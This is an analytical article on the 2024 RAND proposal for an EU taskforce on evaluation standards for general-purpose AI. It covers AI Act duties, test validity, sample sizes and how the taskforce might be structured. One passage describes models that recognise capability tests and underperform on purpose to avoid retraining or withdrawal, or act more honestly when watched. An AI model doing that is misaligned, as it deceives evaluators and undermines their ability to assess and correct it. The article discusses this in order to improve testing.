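# The 2024 proposal by Patricia Paskov and co-authors for an EU taskforce on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI

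## EU law and AI model testing when the proposal was written in 2024

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed that the European Union set up a body of independent experts to write and update standards for testing general-purpose AI models. The paper appeared in November 2024, three months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but no EU document then explained how to run such a test properly.

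### General-purpose models and how people test them

"General-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, is the Act's name for what most people in the field call a foundation model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the obvious example. The legal definition requires "significant generality", which is vague, but the Act's preamble gives a rough size. A model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the research organisation RAND, quotes the passage. This Smith is not the one who co-wrote the Taskforce paper.

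That is a low bar, but the heavier duties apply only to a smaller group, GPAI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Smith and colleagues report that in 2024 the European Commission thought this threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group.

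An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do or tends to do. Paskov and colleagues name three common kinds:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right.
- In red-teaming, the testers play the attacker. In a 2022 exercise that the paper cites, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had people talk to language models and try to provoke harmful answers.
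- A human uplift study measures people as well as the model. Researchers give some participants access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets with a task. The paper's example is a 2024 RAND study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest on planning large-scale biological attacks. They subtitled it "Results of a Red-Team Study", so the categories overlap in practice.

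None of these tests measures what happens once millions of people use the model, which is what regulators care about. Paskov and colleagues treat the results as a proxy for capability, meaning how a model *could* behave in the real world, and alignment, meaning how it *would* behave. A model might be able to explain how to make a nerve agent and still refuse nearly every time, so a regulator can learn little about alignment from a test of capability.

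By 2024 much already depended on these proxies. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, evaluation results determined a model's "AI Safety Level" and the safeguards the company had to put in place. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar frameworks. In the spring of 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to check whether their models had crossed them. The British and American governments had each founded an AI Safety Institute with evaluation among its main jobs. But the company promises were voluntary, and even the US executive order of October 2023 only required developers to report the results of tests they had chosen to run, as Smith and colleagues point out, whereas the EU made the tests themselves compulsory. This is why the Taskforce paper is about the EU, although three of its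 four authors worked for an American institution.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for providers, the companies that develop GPAI models and place them on the EU market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. These additional duties apply to open-source models too.

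The one-sentence evaluation duty requires providers to test their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It took effect on 2 August 2025, about eight months after the paper appeared.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the GPAI rules, is responsible for the second step. Article 92 lets the Office run its own evaluations, either to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It may also demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Article 92 applies only from 2 August 2026, which is later than the provider's duty began to apply.

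What the Commission can do with the results is in Article 93. It may request that a provider

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which apply to GPAI providers generally;
- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The middle item allows a demand for mitigation only after an evaluation under Article 92, carried out by the AI Office or by experts acting for the Commission. A bad result in the provider's own tests is not enough, though it would give the Office a good reason to start testing. Paskov and colleagues cite the first two items together as the route from a test result to safety measures, which is slightly imprecise because the first item does not mention Article 55. It covers evaluations only because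 the documentation that every provider owes includes its testing processes and results.

The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The provider must have intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rules, withheld or falsified information, ignored a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. A poor evaluation result is not itself grounds for a fine, but it can lead to one if the Commission requests mitigation because of it and the provider does not comply. The provider has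 a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider facing a fine after a poor result would presumably challenge the original evaluation, questioning whether the sample was large enough, the prompts were fair, and others could reproduce the result.

### The missing yardstick

In November 2024 the Commission would have had little guidance to offer on how to test models. Article 55 of the AI Act refers to "standardised protocols" as though they already existed. Smith and colleagues had pointed out in August that the Act requires state-of-the-art testing but does not specify which benchmarks to use. Paskov and colleagues add that the AI Office had not yet determined its own procedures for evaluating models. Article 92 leaves those procedures to an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, which the Commission did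 not adopt until 2026.

In 2024, no EU text defined how thorough a model evaluation had to be to meet the state of the art. Two providers might each have tested whether their model could help somebody attack a power grid. One might have run a benchmark once, with plain prompts and no tools, and reported a low score. The other might have fine-tuned its model, let it run code, repeated the test many times and reported a higher score with a margin of error. The scores may well have differed only because the second provider did more elicitation, the attempt to bring out the most that a model can do. Both could have said that they had performed a model evaluation, though an official who objected that the first fell short of the state of the art would probably have been right.

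An evaluation standard would make that distinction. For the proposal's purposes, such a standard is an agreed rule for how to design, run or report a test, not for how safe a model must be. The official in the example could use one to reject the first provider's result as uninformative, but not to declare the second provider's model too dangerous to sell.

### Where the rules could have come from

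The Act's drafters provided for two kinds of document that could spell out the duty, and two advisory bodies that might help. Of these four, only the Code of Practice existed in any form in November 2024, as a first draft.

The strongest instrument is the harmonised standard. The European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write these at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the provider does not comply.

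Nobody was writing such a standard for GPAI models, however. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief that the Commission's in-house research centre, the JRC, published soon after the Act was adopted, describes the request. It covered ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, all for "high-risk AI systems", meaning AI in uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. It left out the obligations for GPAI models. Article 40 does tell the Commission to request standards for those too, "as applicable", but a request made in late 2024 would not have helped soon. The JRC found that the existing work was behind schedule because committees struggled to agree even on the scope of new items, and the Commission's FAQ gives 2026 as the expected date for the first results,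 three years after the request.

Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55 allows providers to rely on the voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code and allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

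Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session for drafting the Code of Practice on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four groups then took up the work, including one on identifying and assessing systemic risk. The European Commission planned for chairs appointed by the AI Office to combine the participants' submissions over three rounds of drafting up to April 2025. The first draft came out on 14 November, a week before the Taskforce paper went online.

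The Scientific Panel is the more technical of the two advisory bodies. Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, it consists of experts independent of any AI provider who advise the AI Office, chiefly on GPAI models. They can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the triggers for an evaluation under Article 92. Their tasks also include "contributing to the development of tools and methodologies" for evaluating what models can do. When Paskov and colleagues introduce the Panel, they leave out "contributing to" and quote the phrase only from "development" onwards, which makes the job sound bigger than it is, although their appendix has the full wording.

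The Advisory Forum has a broader and looser remit. Article 67 makes it a balanced group of stakeholders, including industry, that advises the Commission and the AI Board, the committee of member states' representatives. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats, and the Forum may set up sub-groups on specific questions. Neither article gives its body the power to issue binding rules. When Paskov and her co-authors proposed housing their Taskforce in one of the two bodies, both existed only in the text of the Act. The Commission appointed the members of both on 1 June 2026.

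### The paper and its authors

Patricia Paskov, Lukas Berglund and Everett Smith were fellows in RAND's Technology and Security Policy programme when they wrote the proposal with Lisa Soder, who worked at Interface, a European think tank on technology policy. They say they wrote mainly for the AI Office and the chairs and participants of the groups drafting the Code, and secondarily for AI Safety Institutes, testing organisations, providers and standards bodies. This helps explain why they list commitments on documentation and model access that providers would make to the Taskforce, and suggest writing them into the Code, which they expected to be final by May 2025. The first draft was already out, so there was limited time left to add them.

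Paskov came to AI from development economics. Her RAND profile lists large randomised controlled trials that she designed and managed with the World Bank and Innovations for Poverty Action, on subjects such as financial inclusion and mental health. The paper uses the vocabulary of such trials, including internal and external validity, treatment groups and statistical power.

The proposal is a RAND working paper, a format for sharing early ideas and collecting comments. It had not completed formal peer review or professional editing, and RAND asks anyone who cites it to make its status clear. It reports no experiment or survey. The authors say they drew on literature, current policy and their own expertise, and they suggest interviews, surveys and forecasting as ways for others to estimate what a Taskforce would achieve. They presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest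 machine-learning conferences, in the "Regulatable ML" workshop on the gap between machine-learning research and regulation.

The conference's websites carry two different abstracts for *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. The abstract on the workshop's page lists the same four criteria for a good evaluation as the full paper: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The one on a second conference page lists only robustness, results reproducibility and interoperability. The shorter list is probably older, since the full paper's impact statement still contains the phrase "robust, reproducible, and interoperable evaluations", apparently left over from an earlier draft. If so, Paskov and colleagues seem to have split robustness into the two kinds of validity and renamed interoperability as portability.

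## The argument for common standards in AI evaluation

Common standards would take up testers' time, so the case for them depends on showing that tests go wrong without them. Paskov and colleagues proposed that a test should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability if a regulator is to rely on it. They drew partly on standards for products such as chemicals and medical devices, and presented the list as a starting point for discussion.

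### Internal validity

A test has internal validity if its result is true of the model under the test's conditions and is not caused by a flaw in the method. In 2024, Paskov and her co-authors could cite several studies in which benchmark scores changed substantially when researchers reworded the questions or altered the format. Scores also varied between identical runs. Kamilė Lukošiūtė had found noisy results over ten runs of the GPQA science benchmark, using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

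Newer models' scores also depend on the instructions testers use. *NIBench* (2026), a benchmark of brain-imaging analysis, gave 19 language models 56 tasks under two sets of instructions, one of which left out the analysis protocol. Every model did worse without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.09 for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and 0.38 for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some of that drop is fair, since choosing a protocol is part of the job and the task was harder without one. But the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 0.15 with the protocol and by 0.29 without it, so anyone comparing them needs to know which instructions the testers used.

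*BioStudyBench* (2026) ran eight models three times each on 25 biomedical tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 12.9 percentage points for one model with access to the data and tools, compared with 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each task is worth four points, so the first model's score typically varied by about three tasks by chance alone.

Too few questions can also make a score useless for a decision. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 independent questions correctly. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.8 points either way. The model's true rate, meaning the share of all such questions it would answer correctly, could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. If a company has promised to apply a safety measure at 65%, it cannot tell from this test whether to do so. With 1,000 questions, the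 margin shrinks to about 3 points and the range narrows to 57–63%, so the company can be fairly confident that the model is below 65%.

A model whose true rate was 65% would score 60% or lower on about 8% of 200-question tests, but on fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-question tests.

Someone also has to decide how the margin of error affects when the safety measure applies. If the measure applies whenever the upper end of the range reaches 65%, a small test counts against the provider, who then has a reason to add questions. If it applies only when the lower end passes 65%, the provider has a reason to test less, because its model can score up to 71% on a 200-question test without triggering the measure, compared with about 68% on the longer test. An evaluation standard can require everyone to report the margin, but choosing between these rules is a decision about acceptable risk, which falls outside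 such a standard.

Paskov and colleagues suggest that standards specify sample sizes, significance tests and statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Testers would also disclose their settings, randomise the order of questions, and provide evidence that the questions had not leaked into the model's training data, since a test is of little use if the model has already seen the answers.

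### External validity

External validity is how well a test score indicates what the model does outside the test, and even a precise score can be a poor guide to this. External validity includes whether the test measures what the tester says it measures.

The paper's main example is Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. Meta had tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but its tests did not account for people removing the safeguards by fine-tuning (further training), so the results were a weak proxy for real-world risk. Paskov and colleagues cite a study of Llama 2 to show how cheaply safeguards can be removed, though Llama 3 was probably vulnerable too.

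At least one developer has since tested for this. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions before the model's release in 2025, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

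METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and found that the company had followed five of METR's six most urgent recommendations, including all four on elicitation, and 8 of the 17 overall. OpenAI did not share the thresholds it used to classify a model as high-risk, so outsiders could judge how it had tested gpt-oss but not what result would have stopped the release.

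Paskov returned to the subject with other co-authors in May 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) assessed 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against four "proportional evaluation" criteria (PE1 to PE4). These criteria concern the risks particular to open weights and are separate from the four properties in the 2024 proposal. Open-weight models need their own tests because, as Casper et al. point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people can modify them arbitrarily and use them without oversight, and nobody can recall them once they have spread.

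One of the 37 families met all four criteria, and most met none. The reviewers had proposed the criteria themselves, so the low pass rate is not very surprising, but strict grading less easily explains why most families met none.

To improve external validity, the 2024 paper recommends that testers define the risk clearly, design the test with experts in the relevant field and use strong elicitation. They should also document how the test conditions differ from real use. For red-teaming, that includes how they chose the experts and how long those experts had with the model.

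### Reproducibility and portability

A test is reproducible if the same data, code, methods and conditions lead to consistent results. It is portable if different organisations can run it easily on their own hardware. An official who repeats a provider's test on the provider's machines and gets the same score has confirmed that the test is reproducible, but may still be unable to run it on other machines.

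Reproducibility is the least well supported of the four. Paskov and colleagues give no example of a failure and say only that the subject had received little attention. They accept that reproducibility may not suit every kind of test, but ask testers who do without it to justify the omission carefully. Other testers would release their data and code securely and document everything from the operating system to the statistical analysis. The release needs to be secure because openly published questions tend to end up in training data, and the test then loses internal validity.

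*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence a year later. It scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on nine kinds of background information, from 0 for none to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86, but reports scored much lower on what access the testers had to the model (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). These scores measure only the reporting, and a badly reported test may still have been a good one, but nobody can repeat a test without knowing what access it needs. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and Paskov's open-weight review, so the finding is not entirely independent of her work.

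The main argument for portability is that it would reduce costs. Several parties may need to test the same model under the AI Act, and building the tests from scratch each time would be wasteful. Some shared tools existed in 2024, including METR's Task Standard, a common format for tasks, and Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software. Paskov and co-authors wanted software that works with any model, lets testers use each other's elicitation methods and protects confidential information. They thought this might also help smaller companies, because high compliance costs favour large ones.

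But software does not give outsiders access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), again including Casper, report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often receive limited access and information and little time.

### Trials with human participants

Human uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model, are probably the hardest evaluations to standardise. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 people and interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such trials. RAND published a first version in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

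The interviews covered 16 trials with a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 19 percentage points, so a trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

Sample size is a familiar problem with a known remedy, but other difficulties are specific to AI. A provider may update the model partway through a trial, so that participants use different versions. One interviewee found that the same model began to refuse far more requests. Members of the control group can use another chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Researchers who want to know what a terrorist could do with a model have to recruit students or professionals instead. They also cannot simply rerun the trial when the next model comes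 out, because they need new participants each time.

Interviewees suggested that providers keep a fixed version of a model available for the length of a trial, and that researchers share libraries of tasks and agree on conventions for control groups. No single team can arrange all this, which is a good argument for some kind of common standard. The interviews offer less support for relying on one approved trial to settle whether a model is safe. Paskov and her co-authors conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, since weak or poorly documented studies could lead to false confidence or needlessly burdensome rules.

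### Why the standards would have to change

Good testing practice soon becomes outdated, and Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could do harm if nobody updates them. Models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, people find new ways to misuse them, and old benchmarks leak into training data. A provider required to run an outdated test will spend effort on a result that means little, and researchers will have less reason to invent a better test if the rules do not recognise it. Paskov and colleagues therefore want "adaptive" standards, which anticipate changes in technology and risk and adjust to them quickly.

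IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model which recognises a test of dangerous capabilities may underperform, because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. It may also appear more honest or cooperative in a test of its behaviour than it would be in ordinary use. This threatens external validity, but the practices listed in the 2024 paper do not address it, and a standard fixed in November 2024 would probably have left it out.

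Changing the rules also causes problems, which the paper does not discuss. If the test changes every year, a higher score may be due to the model or to the test. Providers also need to know months before a release what they will have to do. It would help to keep the general rules stable and revise the specific ones. A rule that requires reporting the margin of error should remain useful for decades, but one that names a benchmark is useful only until models get nearly every question right.

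### How standards could backfire

Paskov and colleagues expect that standards will "almost certainly" create extra work for evaluators inside and outside companies. Too much of it could deter newcomers when skilled evaluators are scarce, and discourage existing evaluators from experimenting with new methods. Portable software would offset some of the burden by reducing the engineering, but the long lists of things to document would add to it.

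Paskov later co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science* on how much burden is reasonable. It proposes a three-step test for deciding whether to require a given evaluation. The burdens to weigh include computing power, development effort and disruption to deployment, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive also co-wrote the paper. An evaluation that provides no meaningful information about the risk fails the test immediately, however small its burden.

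The other danger is a false sense of security. Officials may conclude that a company that has met the standard has the risk under control, and neglect other measures that would do more good. Paskov and her co-authors cite Gabriel Mukobi's *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024) for this point. Mukobi also questioned whether evaluations improve our understanding of AI risks very much, and whether a better understanding would lead anyone to reduce them. Standards might improve understanding by making the results more accurate, but they cannot make a company or a regulator act on those results.

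The paper has no direct answer to this. It lists other approaches that could complement standards or replace them:

- regulating outcomes rather than test methods
- making companies share more about their systems and internal tests
- investing in shared testing infrastructure
- developing standards from the bottom up, for instance through open competitions
- paying people who find risks or vulnerabilities

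These are reasonable ideas, but none shows that Mukobi is wrong. Paskov and co-authors state in their conclusion that the proposal assumes "well-formulated" standards will support effective risk assessment, and they concede elsewhere that it will be difficult to tell whether the standards work.

They could have answered that test results can create false security even without a standard. Meta's results for Llama 3 could reassure a careless reader in 2024 without one, and a rule requiring the company to state what it had not tested would have made the results less reassuring. The sceptics' case is also unproven. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, treats the gap between test results and real safety as a plausible pattern in current practice, not a settled empirical law.

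### Why start in the EU?

Paskov and colleagues wanted to start in the EU because in 2024 only the EU made evaluations compulsory, and they assumed that standards carry more weight when they come from an institution that can impose them. They also thought that EU standards might spread.

American states have since passed laws of their own, so the first reason needs another look. The requirements differ quite a lot:

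- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, their own accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).
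- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

In the introduction to their uplift study, Paskov and colleagues write that the Californian and New York laws require public reporting of safety evaluations, whereas the AI Act requires the evaluations themselves. Illinois goes further by bringing in outside auditors, though they can check a company's procedures without running a new test on its model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the federal government's pre-release review "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse risk export controls or other intervention. The review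 is also secretive and apparently leaves out open-weight models.

The EU is no longer the only jurisdiction putting legal pressure on developers over safety testing, but its law still addresses the testing itself most directly. The new state laws arguably strengthen the case for common standards, since published results are of limited use if every company measures something different, but they weaken the case for leaving the EU to set those standards.

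The hope that EU rules will spread rests on what scholars call the Brussels effect, which has a legal and a commercial form. In the legal form, foreign governments adopt EU standards, which could happen through cooperation between AI Safety Institutes or through CEN's working agreement with its international counterpart, ISO. In the commercial form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because it is easier than having two sets of practices.

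For the commercial form, Paskov and colleagues cite estimates that the EU has between 15% and 22% of the AI market. The lower figure is weakly supported, because the source they cite for it gives the EU's share of world economic output, not of AI sales. A market of roughly that size might still change how companies test. A provider that sells the same model worldwide has to evaluate it properly only once, and gains little by running a worse test for its American customers.

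Safety measures may not spread beyond the EU so easily. If a bad evaluation result leads the Commission to demand changes, the provider can make them everywhere, but it can also withdraw the model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

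## The proposed Taskforce and its powers, members and independence

Paskov and colleagues wanted a permanent group of vetted, independent researchers to write the missing standards and keep them current. They proposed placing it inside a body the AI Act had already created, which would give it a legal basis and close ties to the regulator. They named two candidates, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, but did not choose between them.

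### Inside the Panel or the Forum

Under either option, members could be academics, people from civil society, firms that audit models, regulators, and government experts serving in a personal capacity. The options differ mainly in how they treat industry.

Members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of every AI provider, so a Taskforce housed there could not include employees of companies such as OpenAI or Google. This would protect its independence but exclude many of the people who know most about how general-purpose AI models behave in tests. Paskov and colleagues would let them contribute from outside, through regular channels.

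If the Taskforce were a sub-group of the Advisory Forum, industry experts could be full members. The Taskforce would gain their knowledge, but they would help write the rules the AI Office uses to judge their employers' tests. The Act requires a balance of commercial and non-commercial interests in the Forum as a whole but not in each sub-group, and a sub-group on model testing would attract the companies with the most at stake.

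The Forum also has less freedom to start work. Under Article 67, it prepares opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, and it need only meet twice a year. It has 174 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. A sub-group could meet more often, but the Commission or the Board would still have to request its first standard. The Panel has at most 60 members, who may take up tasks on their own initiative under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the Panel works. The Panel therefore seems like the better place for the Taskforce, at least for writing standards.

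### From a list of risks to an audited test

The Taskforce would help the Panel maintain a list of systemic risks, starting from the list in the Code of Practice, and would match each risk with experiments that could show it was present. It would also publish updated standards regularly, for example every twelve months or after a "qualified alert", the Panel's formal warning about a model, and identify tests for which standards would not improve safety.

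The third duty is quality control. The Taskforce would set rules of conduct for third-party evaluators, decide which of them to approve, and review them periodically. It would also audit the methods and results of evaluations run by providers, third-party evaluators and the AI Office, both before and after a model's release.

A provider might want to know whether its new model could help somebody attack a power grid. That question is too vague to test, so the Taskforce's list would describe a more specific risk, such as a person with ordinary programming skills using the model to get from a utility's office network into the system that controls its substations. The matching experiment might have the model attempt the same break-in on a simulated utility.

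The standards would set out how the provider should run the experiment. They might require it to give the model suitable tools, allow several hours per attempt and report the margin of error. If the model fails all 20 of the provider's attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still about 14%, because there were so few attempts.

An approved evaluator then makes 100 attempts, and the model succeeds in nine. The Taskforce would audit both tests. A model with a true success rate of 9% would fail 20 times in a row about 15% of the time, so the provider's result may have been due to chance, or the provider may have stopped each attempt too early. The Taskforce would need the logs to find out, and might have to ask for a rerun. It would also audit any test the AI Office ran itself under Article 92.

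The Taskforce would not decide whether 9% was too dangerous. If attackers later broke into a real utility by a route the simulation had left out, the Taskforce should use the incident report to revise both the description of the risk and the experiment. This is a lot of work for one risk and one model, and Paskov and colleagues do not estimate how many people it would take.

### What providers would have to supply

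The proposal's Appendix B lists the commitments that the authors hoped to write into the Code of Practice. Providers would document the training data, computing power and number of parameters, along with benchmark scores and the model's responses. They would describe their elicitation methods and report the calendar time and employee-hours spent on each evaluation. Reporting the hours is sensible because a low score means less if the testers spent little time on the evaluation. Providers would also share incident reports, forecasts of capabilities, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

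The demands for access go further. Providers would supply:

- the model as customers will use it
- "white-box" access, which lets testers examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers
- versions without the technical safety mitigations
- a way to fine-tune the model through a programming interface
- other models in the same family, and separate components such as moderation filters and system prompts
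- the training data, or descriptions and examples of it

Versions without safety mitigations would let testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

How much a provider would have to supply would depend on the risk. Oddly, the AI Office would decide what documentation was sufficient, but the Taskforce would decide how much access it needed. Companies would probably resist letting an advisory body decide that, though the depth of access is not extreme. The Commission's draft rules for its own evaluations also mentioned source code and model weights, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported.

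Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that deep access could expose trade secrets, and suggest three protections. An interface could let testers study a model's internals without receiving its parameters. Testers could also work in secure rooms on the provider's premises, or sign confidentiality agreements with legal penalties. Secure rooms allow the deepest access but reduce portability.

Confidentiality agreements can also hide too much. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that the agreements should be public, so that readers of an audit know what kinds of information the auditors could not disclose.

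All of this depends on the provider's consent. A company that did not sign the Code would have no obligations to the Taskforce under Appendix B, and the Panel's ordinary procedure for obtaining information is much more limited. Under the European Commission's 2025 rules, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the Panel to request documents from a provider. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the contributors to the task see the documents. The procedure does not cover access to the model itself.

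### Why not leave it to the standards organisations?

Paskov and colleagues considered leaving the standards to CEN and CENELEC, to ISO, or to the evaluators or providers themselves. They preferred the Panel or the Forum because of their existing infrastructure, mix of expertise and connection to the regulator.

Speed is a stronger reason. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) report in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update. At that pace, a standard begun in November 2024 would appear in late 2027 and might not be updated until after 2032. CEN and CENELEC must also follow ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, as closely as possible, so a dispute in an international committee can delay a European standard.

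General-purpose models also fit badly into this system. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that conventional risk standards start from a product's intended use, and a large language model may not have a specific one. As a quicker option, they suggest that the standards organisations could publish technical reports before a full standard is ready.

The Taskforce would still need to work with these organisations. In the Forum, it would sit alongside them and could use CEN's agreement with ISO as a route to international standards. A Taskforce in the Panel would have to build those links itself.

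The larger difficulty is legal, because a provider that followed the Taskforce's standards would not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Neither the Panel nor the Forum can impose the standards, which weakens one of the proposal's reasons for starting in the EU.

Another body would have to give the Taskforce's standards legal force. CEN and CENELEC could adopt them, but that would bring back the delay. The Commission could also adopt them as "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption under Article 41 of the AI Act, but only if it had first asked the standards organisations for a harmonised standard and not received a suitable one.

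Common specifications can be very precise. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, those for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV set the number of experiments, the measurements to record and the thresholds a test must exceed. So the EU knows how to regulate the quality of a test in detail, though language models change much faster than HIV tests.

Even without legal force, the standards could influence what counts as "state of the art" under Article 55. But a provider might object to a recent method because, as Pouget and Zuhdi note, the Commission has said that the phrase refers to well-established techniques, not the latest experimental research. Customers, investors and insurers could also press companies to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, treats this pressure as a stopgap until formal requirements exist.

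### The models for the Taskforce

The idea of overseeing evaluators comes from American accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold the company consulting services and feared losing a lucrative client. Private firms still carry out the audits, but the PCAOB inspects their work.

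In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues reviewed research on audits in many fields and recommended a similar board for AI. In one study they cite, auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those the board could not inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. In another, inspections raised audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

This is decent evidence for inspecting auditors, but it comes from a large and mature profession. Skilled AI evaluators are scarce, as Paskov and colleagues stress, so inspections that drive out the weaker ones might leave too few to do the work.

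It also matters who pays the evaluators. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they audited. They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose AI auditors, or that a central fund could pay them. The Taskforce proposal leaves open who would pay evaluators. An approved evaluator might therefore still depend on the provider for its next contract, and in that case the Taskforce's approval would make its reports look more independent than they were.

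The case for a permanent body comes from Manheim and colleagues, who argue that creating standards without a board to maintain them is "actively harmful" because inconsistent rules multiply and nobody decides when an old one has lapsed. In the journal version, *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), they write more cautiously that current approaches "can be" harmful. Manheim commented on the Taskforce paper before its release.

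His board would mainly provide guidance. Auditors would establish the facts about a company, including its management and safety culture, and regulators would decide what to require of it. The Taskforce would have a narrower scope, covering only evaluations, but more power over the people who carry them out.

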